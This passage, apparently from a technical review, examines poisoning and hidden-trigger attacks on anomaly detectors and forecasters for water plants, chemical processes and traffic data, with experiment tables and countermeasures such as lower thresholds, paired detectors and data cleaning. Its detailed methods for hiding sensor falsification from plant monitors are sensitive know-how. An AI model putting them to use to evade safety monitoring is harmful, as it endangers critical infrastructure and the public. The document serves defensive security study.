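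In one attack, the computer submits negative values for a pair of programs. The operator can easily stop this by discarding any local model that contains a negative value. In another, the computer reports many rare launches unrelated to the planned attack. These launches fill the low end of the score distribution, which lowers the thresholds for every anomaly category.

Suppose the global model contains 1,000 pairs of programs and the detector raises an alarm for the rarest 1%, or 10 pairs. If the attacker reports 100 made-up pairs, all rarer than the real pair needed for the attack, the model then contains 1,100 pairs and the rarest 1% is 11 pairs, all made up. The real pair no longer raises an alarm, although its count hasn't changed.

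Limiting each computer's share of all recorded launches wouldn't prevent this, because the made-up pairs add very few launches and the threshold depends on the number of different rare pairs. F-Secure describes a class of defence that looks for poisoned local models and discards them before they affect the global one. For this attack, the operator would need to notice an unusual number of rare pairs, since each record could be plausible on its own.

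### One falsified sensor as a constrained problem

Attackers of industrial plants face a harder task, because the value they falsify also controls the process. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extends the work on water plants introduced in the first section. In its tests, the attacker controls one sensor, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value.

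The detector is again the regularly retrained autoencoder. Let D be the clean training data, P the poison, A the planned attack and V a set of normal validation data. The attacker looks for the P that minimises

L(A, w), where w is the model fitted to D and P together,

subject to g(P) ≤ τ and g(V) ≤ τ.

L is the refitted model's error in reconstructing the attack, g is the detection score, and τ is the alarm threshold. If the model reconstructs the attack well enough, the attack's own score also stays below τ and the detector misses it.

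The constraints forbid both the poison and normal data from raising an alarm, so the operator sees no change in everyday operation. A release check that uses only normal data would pass every detector that meets the constraint on V.

The poison is hard to compute because it influences the outcome only through the fitted model. Neighbouring windows also overlap, so each false reading appears in several of them and must fit with the readings before and after it. A "poisoning sample" is therefore a long stretch of data that covers at least one full cycle of a periodic signal. In tests on artificial signals, each poisoning sample had 1,000 time steps, and the clean training set was ten times as long.

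Kravchik and colleagues used two search methods. Interpolation moves the false signal towards the planned attack in the largest steps that raise no alarm. The back-gradient method estimates how a change in the poison would alter the refitted model, and takes smaller steps. Both assume that the attacker knows the detector's design and training settings. The researchers consider this realistic because states sponsor many attacks on industrial systems.

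With unlimited time, these methods could make the detector accept any attack on the artificial signals except one beyond the range of values the network could produce. Many attacks needed several times as much poison as clean training data. Kravchik and colleagues stopped the search after 300 rounds because ordinary drift would undo a very long attack and an operator might notice it.

The location of the false value also affected how large a change the attack could hide. The artificial signals ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. For windows of 12 to 42 readings, the back-gradient method could hide a change of 0.9 that began at the signal's lowest point and stayed mostly within its normal range. At the highest point, where any increase leaves that range, it could hide a change of only 0.35 to 0.4.

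### Results on three water systems

The main tests used SWaT, a dataset from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. It has 51 signals, recorded every second for seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and colleagues selected seven attacks that falsify a tank-level reading so that the tank overflows or runs dry. For each attack, they trained the autoencoder on only three or four related signals.

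The table gives the number of poisoning samples that interpolation needed to hide each attack. The window is the number of consecutive readings that the model reconstructs together. All signals run from −0.5 to 0.5, so a threshold of 0.2 allows errors of up to a fifth of the normal range.

| Window | Attack 3, threshold 0.1 | Attack 7, threshold 0.2 | Attack 16, threshold 0.1 | Attack 31, threshold 0.1 | Attack 32, threshold 0.2 | Attack 33, threshold 0.2 | Attack 36, threshold 0.2 |
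|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | failed | 31 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | failed | 29 | 5 | 11 | 35 |
| 30 | 8 | 15 | failed | 39 | 5 | 19 | 32 |

Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 settings and the back-gradient method in 20. The back-gradient method never hid attack 31, and it failed on attack 33 with a window of 30. It had done better than interpolation on the artificial signals, where it usually hid larger changes with less poison. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that small steps work better when signals depend closely on one another, as the artificial ones did, and large steps when real sensors are more loosely related.

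Poisoning failed to hide attack 16 in three of four settings. The attack lowers the reported level of a tank by a millimetre per second, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. At a threshold of 0.2, one or two poisoned samples hid the attack for every window, because a gradual change starts with a small residual. At 0.1, both search methods failed for windows of 10 or more. The gradual pace alone doesn't explain these failures, since attack 3 changes the reading at the same rate and interpolation hid it with at most eight samples.

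The other two datasets gave similar but less extensive results. BATADAL is a simulated water-distribution network with 43 variables. In two of its attacks, the reported level of a tank is too low and the tank overflows. Interpolation hid these attacks with one poisoned sample for window lengths of 2 and 10, two samples for a length of 20, and eight for 30. The back-gradient method needed 40 samples for a length of 20 and failed for 30.

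WADI has 126 variables and comes from a physical model of a distribution network. Kravchik and colleagues tested one attack on it, in which a false reading increases chemical dosing. Interpolation needed one to three samples for windows up to 20 and failed at 30, where the back-gradient method succeeded with 32 samples. A defender therefore can't conclude from the failure of one method that an attack is impossible.

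These experiments modelled only a few signals, so they are limited evidence about a detector for a whole plant. An attacker who controls one sensor has to keep its false values consistent with every other signal the detector reconstructs, and a model of 51 signals may contain many more relations than a model of three or four. The water-plant tests also used recorded data, so the plant could not react to the poison.

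### Why the first version stressed robustness

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), the first version of this research, reported that its autoencoder was resilient to poisoning for all ten SWaT attacks considered. The 2021 and 2022 versions present poisoning as effective, although they use the same plant, a similar detector and closely related search methods.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers constructed the attacks. The 2020 version used the false readings recorded during the SWaT attacks, many of which lay far outside anything in the training data. On a scale where the highest training value was 1.0, one tank level reached 1.81, and two attacks on a flow sensor reached about 22.6. For such values to look normal, a detector would have to learn a range several times too wide without raising an alarm in the process.

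Kravchik and Shabtai then reduced the attacks to more moderate values, and four of the ten went undetected. For three of these, adding two related sensors to the model blocked the poisoning again. The fourth went undetected without poison because its residual was already below the threshold of 0.2. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1, they could not hide it with either search method.

The later versions left out three attacks with extreme values on flow and pressure sensors. Kravchik and colleagues rebuilt the remaining seven by applying the same kind of falsification to stretches of normal data, because the recordings contain the false tank levels but not the true ones, and attempts to reconstruct the true levels were too imprecise.

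Simulating attacks on normal data probably made poisoning easier. In a recorded attack, the pumps and valves have already responded to the false level reading, so other signals, which the attacker doesn't control, are unusual too. In a simulated attack, those other signals keep their normal values, so the poison has to change only how the model treats one signal.

Attacks 33 and 36 support this explanation. For both attacks, the 2020 and later versions modelled the same four signals (the tank level, the inflow, a valve and a pump) and used a threshold of 0.2 and, in some tests, a window of 2. The poisoning failed in 2020, even for reduced attacks, but later succeeded with one or two samples. The number of sensors, the threshold and the window therefore can't explain the change. But the researchers also trained the later detector to a lower error and scaled the data differently, so the rebuilt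 attacks may not be the only cause.

In the 2020 tests on artificial signals, the required amount of poison also grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. The centroid formula for a detector that keeps all its data has the same property.

### A plant that reacts to the poison

Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoning on a running process using the Tennessee Eastman plant, a simulated chemical works long used as an engineering benchmark. It has 41 measurements and 12 controls, such as valve settings. Twenty automatic controllers keep it within safe limits, and it shuts down if a pressure, temperature or liquid level goes out of bounds.

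The attacker wants to force a shutdown by falsifying one sensor. To make the attack less obvious, the shutdown should happen in a different part of the plant, and only after the falsification has ended. Such attacks were hard to find because the controllers absorbed small and medium changes, while large ones triggered the safety alarms at once. After an extensive search, Kravchik and colleagues chose four scenarios that worked.

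| Falsified reading | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoning samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow of one raw material, raised | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| Flow out of the separator, raised | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| Flow out of the separator, lowered | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| Flow out of the separator, fixed at one value | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The detector raised alerts in every scenario without poisoning, but after poisoning it raised none in three of them. The 71 alerts in the other scenario came just before the shutdown, after the falsification had ended, so they gave operators no useful warning.

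These results were much harder to obtain than those on recorded data because the plant reacts to the false readings. When a false reading changes, a controller opens or closes a valve, which changes other flows and levels that the detector also monitors. In early attempts, the researchers didn't predict these changes accurately enough, and the poison set off alarms in signals that the attacker hadn't touched.

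Timing was another obstacle, because the same falsification could shut down the plant at one moment and leave it running at another. In the scenario with a lowered separator reading, shutdowns became more common after four rounds of poison, and smaller falsifications were enough to cause them. The poison could therefore shut down the plant before the planned attack, which would draw attention.

The researchers overcame both problems by training two more models on many simulated runs with similar disturbances. One predicted how related signals would respond to the false reading, and the other predicted whether the plant would shut down. The shutdown model's F1 ranged from 0.75 to 1 across scenarios. Someone attacking a real plant would need a comparably good simulator of it, or would have to experiment on the plant itself and risk setting off alarms.

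The researchers used only interpolation in the running simulation, where the controllers' reactions added more noise. The back-gradient method had already given erratic results on recorded signals from the plant, sometimes needing more than 100 samples to hide an attack that interpolation could hide with 15.

The four successes in four attempts can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the researchers selected scenarios in which the underlying attack worked and then tuned the poisoning to each. The experiment does show that a plant that reacts isn't a complete defence. Kravchik and colleagues conclude that tests on recorded data can't predict how poisoning will work in a controlled process.

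### When the attacker has the wrong model

In the experiments so far, the attacker knew the detector exactly. Kravchik and colleagues also tested poison made for one detector on others, using artificial signals throughout. They first changed only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. The attacker prepared poison for plain gradient descent, while the operator trained the detector with Momentum or Adam, two common alternatives.

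The paper's text reports 32 successful poisonings, of which 13 (40%) also worked against detectors trained with the Momentum optimiser and 9 (28%) against detectors trained with Adam. Its detailed results show the same 13 and 9 transfers but only 16 successful settings, so the rates should be 81% and 56%. The figure of 32 probably counts each setting twice, once for each alternative optimiser. In 6 of the 14 settings where the poison failed against the original detector, it worked against at least one of the alternatives.

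A wrong guess about the window mattered more, mainly when the guess was too long. Poison made for a shorter window than the detector used still worked in 18 of 20 combinations, but poison made for a longer window worked in only 3 of 16. Those 16 exclude the window for which the poison had failed even when the guess was right. An attacker who doesn't know the window would do better to assume a short one.

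These window tests added all the poison to the training set at once, so the detector could not reject any of it. This may explain why a longer window offered so little protection here but made poisoning harder in the SWaT tests, where each sample had to pass the detector first. If so, much of the benefit of a long window depends on the operator screening new data before every refit.

In all 70 combinations of settings, poison made for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole signal. The poison reduced both networks' residuals by similar amounts, but the convolutional network's residual stayed above the threshold. The researchers had chosen that network's settings for the best detection of these attacks, so a less well-tuned detector might have less margin. The attacker also didn't try to design poison for both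 networks.

### Lower thresholds, longer windows and two detectors

A lower alarm threshold is the simplest countermeasure that Kravchik and colleagues tested. Hiding SWaT attack 7 required more poisoned samples as the threshold fell, and below a certain value, which depended on the window, they found no way to hide it. A threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the SWaT data, but many of the successful attacks were against a detector using the usual 0.2, four times as high as necessary.

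An operator can't always use the lowest threshold that works on a recording, because drift makes normal residuals grow between refits and a threshold with no margin will produce false alarms. Refitting more often would reduce the false alarms but give the attacker more opportunities to add poison.

Longer windows made the attacker produce more samples in most tests and blocked a few attacks entirely. They lowered detection performance only slightly. Averaged over five runs on all SWaT attacks, F1 was 0.846 for a window of 1 and between 0.824 and 0.831 for windows of 10 to 40.

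The autoencoder's output layer is another safeguard because it can only produce values between −1 and 1, while normal data lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This leaves room for drift but limits how extreme a value the model can learn to reproduce, however much poison it receives. The limit doesn't protect against false readings within the normal range, such as a low level reading from a full tank.

Using two detectors together gave the most promising result. One reconstructed windows of 2 readings and the other windows of 22. An alarm from either counted, so the poison had to avoid triggering either one. The tests used artificial signals and interpolation.

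| Detector | Samples to hide a change of 0.4 | Samples to hide a change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Window of 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

The larger attack needed more than six times as much poison as there was clean training data. Introducing that much poison would take a long time, and the operator might notice it or drift might undo it. But the attack still succeeded, and the test covered only two attack sizes and one pair of windows. An operator would also have to handle false alarms from both detectors. Pairing an autoencoder with a convolutional network might work better, because poison made for one failed against the other, but Kravchik and colleagues didn't test that combination.

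## Experiments with attack records left in the training archive

In the slow-poisoning experiments, most false readings had to stay below the alarm threshold of the detector they were meant to corrupt. An archive that engineers assemble from old files has no such filter. If someone exports a month of historian data as "normal" and an attack took place that month, the attack records enter the training set, however abnormal they look.

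Ozbek and colleagues measured how much damage attack records left in the training data do. They trained 11 detectors on data from SWaT, the water-treatment plant used in the slow-poisoning tests, and then trained them again with contaminated data.

### Eleven detectors and three kinds of contamination

The prepared dataset had 449,919 records, each with 44 sensor and actuator values. Attacks accounted for 54,621 records, or 12%. For ten of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They fitted these detectors only to the about 276,700 normal records in the training set.

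They contaminated the training data in three ways:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise adds no records, but slightly alters the values in some of the normal ones.

The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of clean training records. Ozbek and colleagues ran every combination with three random seeds. They left the validation and test data uncontaminated, and used the labelled validation data to choose a new alarm threshold for each retrained detector.

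The last column of the results table is the clean F1 minus the largest loss across the 12 combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | Clean miss rate | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 when contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive records | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
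| Angle-based detector | Spread of directions to 10 neighbours | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-closest record | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Remainder outside the main directions | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram scores | Rarity of each sensor's value | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
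| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance to large clusters | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts that isolate a record | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre fitted without outliers | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Random injection reversed the ranking even at 1%, the smallest amount. F1 fell from 0.876 to about 0.398 for the local outlier factor, from 0.848 to 0.335 for the nearest-neighbour detector and from 0.874 to 0.305 for the angle-based one. The LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that reads records in sequence, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440.

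At worst, contamination reduced the scores of the three neighbour-based detectors to between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than raising an alarm on every record. Doing that would score 0.22, since 12% of the records are attacks.

PCA, one-class SVM, histogram scores and isolation forest lost at most 0.068. But they were weaker to begin with, and isolation forest missed 42% of attack records even after clean training. They probably catch only the most extreme attacks, which a few planted records can't make look normal.

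### Why neighbour-based detectors fail first

At the 1% level, random injection adds about 2,770 attack records, or one for every 20 in the dataset. To save computing time, the nearest-neighbour detector stores a random sample of 50,000 training records. If the sampling came after the contamination, about 500 attack records remained, an average of 14 for each of the 36 attacks. Five close records are enough to hide an attack.

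The local outlier factor compares the density of records around a new record with the density around its neighbours. A few planted records can form their own sparse cluster. A new attack record that falls into this cluster is about as isolated as its neighbours, so its score looks normal, even though the cluster is tiny compared with the rest of the data.

The angle-based detector identifies a record far outside the data by the fact that all the others lie in roughly the same direction from it. Records planted near it lie in many directions, which removes this sign of an anomaly.

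Isolation forest builds 100 trees by cutting the data at random values of random sensors, and treats records that become isolated after few cuts as anomalies. Each tree uses only 256 training records. At the 1% level, two or three of these are planted, usually from different attacks, so their presence rarely increases the number of cuts needed to isolate each other. Histogram scores divide each sensor's range separately into ten bins, so the planted records are also spread thinly across the bins.

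Two differences in setup may explain why PCA was stable under random injection but not in the poisoning experiments on the Abilene network. The Abilene attacker put all the added variance in the direction of one planned flood, whereas random injection draws on 36 attacks that change different sensors, so much of their influence on the principal components probably cancels out. Ozbek and colleagues also reset the threshold on clean data, while the Abilene detector computed its limit from poisoned data.

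The ordinary autoencoder's F1 fell gradually and was lowest at 10% random injection. A gradual decline is plausible for a network trained to reduce its average error, because a small group of attack records has little weight in that average.

### Why targeting and noise did less damage

Similarity-targeted injection was often less harmful than random injection at low levels, but the neighbour-based detectors failed at higher levels. It was probably less harmful at 1% because the planted records all come from the few attacks that look most normal and don't hide the others. At 10%, the method needs about 27,700 of the roughly 38,200 available attack records, or almost three-quarters, so it differs little from random injection.

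Choosing records near the overall average is also a crude form of targeting, because it ignores which attack the intruder wants to hide.

Feature noise barely affected any detector because it added so little variance to the training data. The noise had a standard deviation 0.15 times the sensor's, which raises the variance of altered records by 0.15², or 2.25%. If 10% of records are altered, the variance of the whole training set rises by only 0.225%, which would move the invented sensor's alarm limit from 106 to 106.007.

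The noise was also random, so it left the sensor's average and its relation to other sensors almost unchanged. Ozbek and colleagues caution that the result doesn't cover biased, coordinated or lasting changes to sensor values. They didn't test a constant offset in one tank-level reading, which would be a much more realistic attack.

### Reading the benchmark's numbers

The random split makes the contamination unusually harmful because records from the same attack, often only seconds apart, can end up in both the training and the test data. The benchmark therefore measures how well a detector performs when its training archive contains part of the attack it must later find. An old attack left in a real archive would do less harm if the next intruder did something different.

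The normal data may also be unusually similar to the test data. Ozbek and colleagues describe their data as pooled from normal and attack files, but their total and attack share exactly match the 449,919 records and 12.14% anomalies that *COMET* gives for SWaT's standard test recording alone. *COMET* lists another 495,000 records for the normal period before the attacks. If the pooled data omit that period, the benchmark is a weak test of drift between training and use.

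In another respect the test is lenient, because the validation data contain about 8,200 labelled attack records and few plants have anything comparable. Resetting the threshold with these labels corrects the inflated alarm limit, one of the main effects of contamination, and leaves only the damage to the ranking of records. A plant that computes its threshold from the contaminated archive could therefore do worse than these figures suggest.

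The LSTM autoencoder's results aren't directly comparable with the others. The model needs consecutive records, so Ozbek and colleagues trained it on the first 70% of the normal file, chose its threshold on the first half of the attack file and tested it on the second half. But they took its planted records from the random training split, which covers all the attacks, so some probably came from the half used for testing. Random sampling also breaks up the time order, so a planted window can combine seconds from unrelated attacks. Learning to rebuild these jumbled sequences may have made the network better at rebuilding anomalies of every kind.

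Ozbek and colleagues also tuned the detectors unequally. They searched hundreds of configurations for each neural network and ranked the finalists partly by F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection, but left most other detectors at or near their default settings. The comparison therefore applies only to these configurations, on one dataset, against contamination that nobody optimised. An attacker who tuned the planted records to a detector might also defeat the ones that look stable here.

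### Contamination in public datasets

Researchers who use public datasets often can't tell whether their training data are clean. Almost half of the Yahoo series have anomalies in their training segments, and three of the five datasets used by *COMET* have unlabelled training data. These three are PSM, which contains server measurements from eBay, and SMAP and MSL, which contain NASA spacecraft telemetry. *AdaTrendLike* uses the same three and assumes that their training data contain no anomalies.

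*Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* assumes only that training windows are mostly normal. This is more realistic than assuming they all are, but a nearest-neighbour detector that fails when 1% of its training records are attacks can fail even when this assumption holds.

Hidden contamination may also make a detector seem more robust in benchmarks than it is. If a supposedly clean training set already contains anomalies, researchers who add more anomalies measure only the additional harm.

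### How new detectors fare with contaminated data

*COMET* retrained eight detectors after replacing 5%, 10% or 25% of the training time steps with artificial anomalies, which were either single-step jumps or 20-step events. Most set the values three standard deviations from the mean, while some added a ramp that grew to three standard deviations. Many would probably stand out in a plot of the data.

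The paper's main measure is VUS-PR, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds and tolerates small errors in alarm timing. The table gives the SWaT scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Clean | 5% contaminated | 25% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 46.8 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| VTT, a transformer that models relations between sensors | 43.7 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| COMET, without updates during testing | 65.5 | 70.6 | 71.8 |

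The LSTM autoencoder's performance hardly changed, even with a quarter of the time steps contaminated. In the benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues, a detector of the same type on data from the same plant lost half its F1 with 1% contamination. The scores and training procedures differ, but the gap is so large that the kind of contamination probably explains much of it. Short artificial jumps don't resemble SWaT's attacks, which last about 25 minutes on average, so a detector that learns to accept the jumps may still catch the attacks.

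COMET's score improved with contamination, which is hard to explain as a real benefit. The experiments used one random seed, so differences of a few points may be chance. VTT's loss is more notable because it was about ten points and appeared at every contamination level. A detector can therefore be sensitive even to artificial anomalies, but passing this test is weak evidence that it would tolerate records from a real attack.

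*AdaTrendLike* comes closer to that case, copying 10% to 50% of the real anomalies from each test set into the training data. For SWaT, the copies make up roughly 1% to 5% of the enlarged training set, similar to the levels in the 11-detector benchmark. The paper scores the detector on the full test set and again with the copied anomalies removed, because a drop on the full set could come entirely from anomalies the detector had seen in training.

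Contamination had little effect on the two spacecraft datasets, where anomalies are mostly spikes and sudden changes. On SWaT, the detector partly learned the smooth, gradual attacks as normal. It follows trends closely, and even after clean training it missed a SWaT attack that changed readings gradually. An attacker who can shape the planted records therefore has good reason to make them change slowly.

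### Removing suspicious records before training

In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) propose a method called Bopeto for automatically deleting bad training records. It needs no labels, no trusted data and no estimate of how much of the archive is contaminated.

The method trains a simple autoencoder on the contaminated data for only ten rounds. After each round, it measures the cosine similarity between every record and its reconstruction, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Each record's score is the standard deviation of the changes in its similarity from one round to the next, which measures how unevenly the network learned that record.

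Normal records are numerous and similar, so the network should learn them in much the same way. It should learn anomalies more erratically. An isolation forest finds records with unusual numbers, and the method deletes them before training the real detector.

Masakuna and colleagues tested Bopeto on ten datasets, including network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images. They mixed known anomalies into the training data in increasing amounts, from 7.2% to 41.2% in the heart recordings. Across eight types of detector, cleaning the data raised F1 by 11.2% on average.

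The local outlier factor benefited most, which fits its weakness in the SWaT benchmark. Its average F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.80 on one intrusion dataset and from 0.18 to 0.76 on another. For the ordinary autoencoder, F1 stayed the same to two decimals on five of the ten datasets. (The paper's separate list of improvements assigns some gains to the wrong datasets, apparently because its columns are shifted.)

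Cleaning also removes good data. Masakuna and colleagues report that Bopeto kept at least 90% of normal records, and that it deleted some even when the training set contained no anomalies. The deleted records tend to lie in sparse regions. In a plant, those could be records of start-ups, maintenance or rare weather, and a detector trained without them may raise an alarm each time these events occur.

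Suppose an archive has 100,000 records, of which 1,000 come from attacks, and cleaning removes 90% of the attack records and 10% of the normal ones. The cleaning deletes 900 attack records and 9,900 normal ones, so about 92% of the deleted records are normal. The archive still contains 100 attack records. If five of them lie close to a planned attack, they can hide it from a nearest-neighbour detector.

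Above about 23% contamination, Bopeto had trouble distinguishing anomalies from normal data, presumably because the anomalies were no longer rare. An attacker could try to get the same effect with far fewer records by making them similar to one another, or by keeping them close to normal operation so that the network learns them smoothly. Masakuna and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the cleaning. They also didn't use data from an industrial plant, where neighbouring readings depend on one another.

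*IMPACT* takes a different approach, but it needs a validation set and a few labelled anomalies. It estimates how removing a training record would change the detector's loss on the validation set. For a training record z and a validation record v, the influence is

I(z, v) = −∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the sum over all validation records is positive, removing z should reduce the validation loss. The method then relabels z as an anomaly and trains on it, so it can learn from the contamination instead of discarding it.

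This estimate can only detect harm that shows up on the validation set. A planted record that hides one particular attack may barely affect the sum if the validation set contains nothing similar. How well the cleaning works therefore depends on which faults and attacks somebody has already collected and labelled.

### Robust losses for alarm thresholds

An operator can also keep every record and limit how much each one affects the alarm threshold. A loss function sets the penalty for the distance between a fitted value and each training value. With squared loss, a record's influence grows in proportion to its distance, so a few extreme records can shift the result substantially. Huber loss behaves like squared loss up to a chosen distance and then grows only linearly, which caps each record's influence.

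In an example with invented numbers, a utility compares the consumption reported by a district's smart electricity meters with a forecast each day. Over 100 days of clean training data, the gap is 1% on 90 ordinary days and 4% on ten very cold ones. The utility fits a typical gap and sets its alarm limit 2.8 percentage points above it. An attacker then adds ten training days with a gap of 20%. With the Huber loss used here, a day's pull on the fitted gap stops growing once the day is more than one percentage point away from it.

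| Loss function | Limit from clean data | Limit with ten planted days |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Huber | 3.9% | 4.0% |

Huber loss almost cancels the attack, but when the data are clean, its limit of 3.9% is just below the gap on cold days. All ten cold days would therefore raise false alarms, compared with none under squared loss. The robust fit gives less weight to rare days, whether they are genuine or planted. The utility could add a slightly larger margin, but it would first have to know that the cold days were genuine.

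An attacker who knows about the Huber loss gains nothing from more extreme values and would plant more days instead. Raising the alarm limit to 4.8% takes ten planted days with a gap of 9% under squared loss, but 80 days under Huber loss. That is a much larger intrusion, but each day is less conspicuous because a gap of 3% is enough, which is below the alarm limit from the start.

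## Experiments with hidden triggers in time-series models

Attack records left in a training archive make a detector miss similar attacks at any time, so an operator who replays such an attack can discover the damage. A hidden trigger is harder to discover because the model behaves normally until a particular short pattern appears in the live data, and ordinary validation data don't contain that pattern.

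Three attacks published since 2024, BackTime, BadTime and TDBA, plant triggers in models that forecast series such as road traffic, weather and electricity use. The three studies used anomaly detectors only to inspect the altered data, and none built a detector on a poisoned forecaster and counted the alarms it missed. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) names anomaly detection among the satellite tasks at risk from poisoning, but the competition it announces uses only forecasting models. The concern about detectors is therefore inferred from work on forecasting.

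### From a steered forecast to a missed alarm

In a forecasting detector, the residual is the forecast error. An attack usually makes it large because the model forecasts normal behaviour. If a trigger makes the model forecast the attack's effect instead, the residual shrinks and the detector may not raise an alarm.

Suppose a detector forecasts a sensor reading of 100 and raises an alarm when the actual reading differs from the forecast by more than 6. An attack that raises the reading to 110 would set off the alarm. If a trigger first raises the forecast to 108, the residual (the gap between reading and forecast) is only 2, and the detector misses the attack. But if the attack fails and the reading stays at 100, the residual is 8 and the trigger causes a false alarm.

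Suppressing a detector's alarms is harder than steering a forecast, because the attacker must make the forecast match the plant's actual behavior on every signal the detector monitors. The detector also scores the trigger readings as they arrive, so those scores must stay below the alarm threshold.

Many detectors make a new forecast after every reading. If the input is the last 12 readings and the trigger is four readings long, the start of the trigger drops out of the input nine readings after the trigger ends. To hide a longer attack, an attacker would probably need repeated triggers or a model that keeps forecasting the attack once it has started.

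### What the three attacks achieved

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced what they describe as the first hidden-trigger attack on forecasts of several variables at once. The attacker alters the training data, and the victim trains the model on it. The attacker wants the forecasts for chosen variables to follow a set pattern when the recent history contains the trigger, and all other forecasts to stay accurate.

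Later studies reran BackTime with 3% of timestamps and 30% of variables altered, but these figures understate how much of the data is poisoned. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker overwrites the four readings before each chosen timestamp and the seven after it. If these stretches don't overlap, a third of all time steps contain some false values, and about 10% of all values in the training set are false.

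Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, measured BackTime's effect on PEMS03, a set of traffic counts from road sensors. Across three forecasting models, the average error on clean inputs was 17.6. On triggered inputs, the forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by 14.2 on average, so the models followed the attacker's pattern slightly more closely than real traffic.

Those forecasts covered only 12 steps. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. They assumed a more powerful attacker, who runs the service that trains the victim's model and can change the training procedure as well as the data. They altered 10% of the training windows by default but report that 1% is enough. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern for one model, trained on hourly readings from an electricity transformer.

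| Forecast length | Model trained on clean data | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 steps | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 steps | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 steps | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

BackTime barely steers forecasts of this length, which it wasn't designed for. BadTime steers them more successfully, although its effect weakens as the forecast gets longer. Across seven datasets and six models, the average distance from the pattern was 0.288 with BadTime and 0.673 with BackTime, while the error on clean inputs rose by only 0.7% with BadTime.

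For the transformer model at 96 steps, BadTime's distance from the pattern (0.336) was smaller than the model's ordinary forecast error on clean data (0.435). An alarm threshold set high enough to allow ordinary errors might therefore also allow an attack that follows the pattern. But these figures are averages, and a single large residual can raise an alarm.

TDBA, the attack by Liu and colleagues, adds a delay between the trigger and its effect that can differ between variables. In their example, an attacker sends a trigger at 18:00 so that the model forecasts congestion on side roads at 18:30 and on the main road at 19:00. Liu and colleagues altered 3% of timestamps and 30% of variables, as in the BackTime reruns.

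On weather data, the two versions of TDBA came within 3.5 and 3.7 of the attacker's pattern on average, compared with 23.2 for BackTime. On PEMS03 the gap was much smaller, with averages of 19.7 and 17.2 for TDBA and 22.0 for BackTime. A simple attack that took its triggers from genuine data averaged 18.6 on PEMS03, better than one of the TDBA versions. On the transformer data, one version of TDBA did worse than BackTime. The comparison also favours TDBA, because BackTime cannot give each variable its own delay.

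The experiments tested only short delays. A seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes for traffic counts taken every five minutes. The experiments therefore don't show that the attack works with delays of an hour or more, as in the example.

### How visible the altered data were

Lin and colleagues argue that people can't reliably judge by eye whether someone has altered a time series, so they measure how visible the changes are with two anomaly detectors, USAD, which is built from autoencoders, and GDN, which forecasts each variable from related ones. Xiang and colleagues used the same detectors to compare BackTime and BadTime. The table gives the detectors' AUC, averaged over six forecasting models.

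| Dataset | USAD on BackTime | USAD on BadTime | GDN on BackTime | GDN on BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (transformer, hourly) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| ETTh2 (transformer, hourly) | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| ETTm1 (transformer, 15 minutes) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| ETTm2 (transformer, 15 minutes) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Weather | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Exchange rates | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

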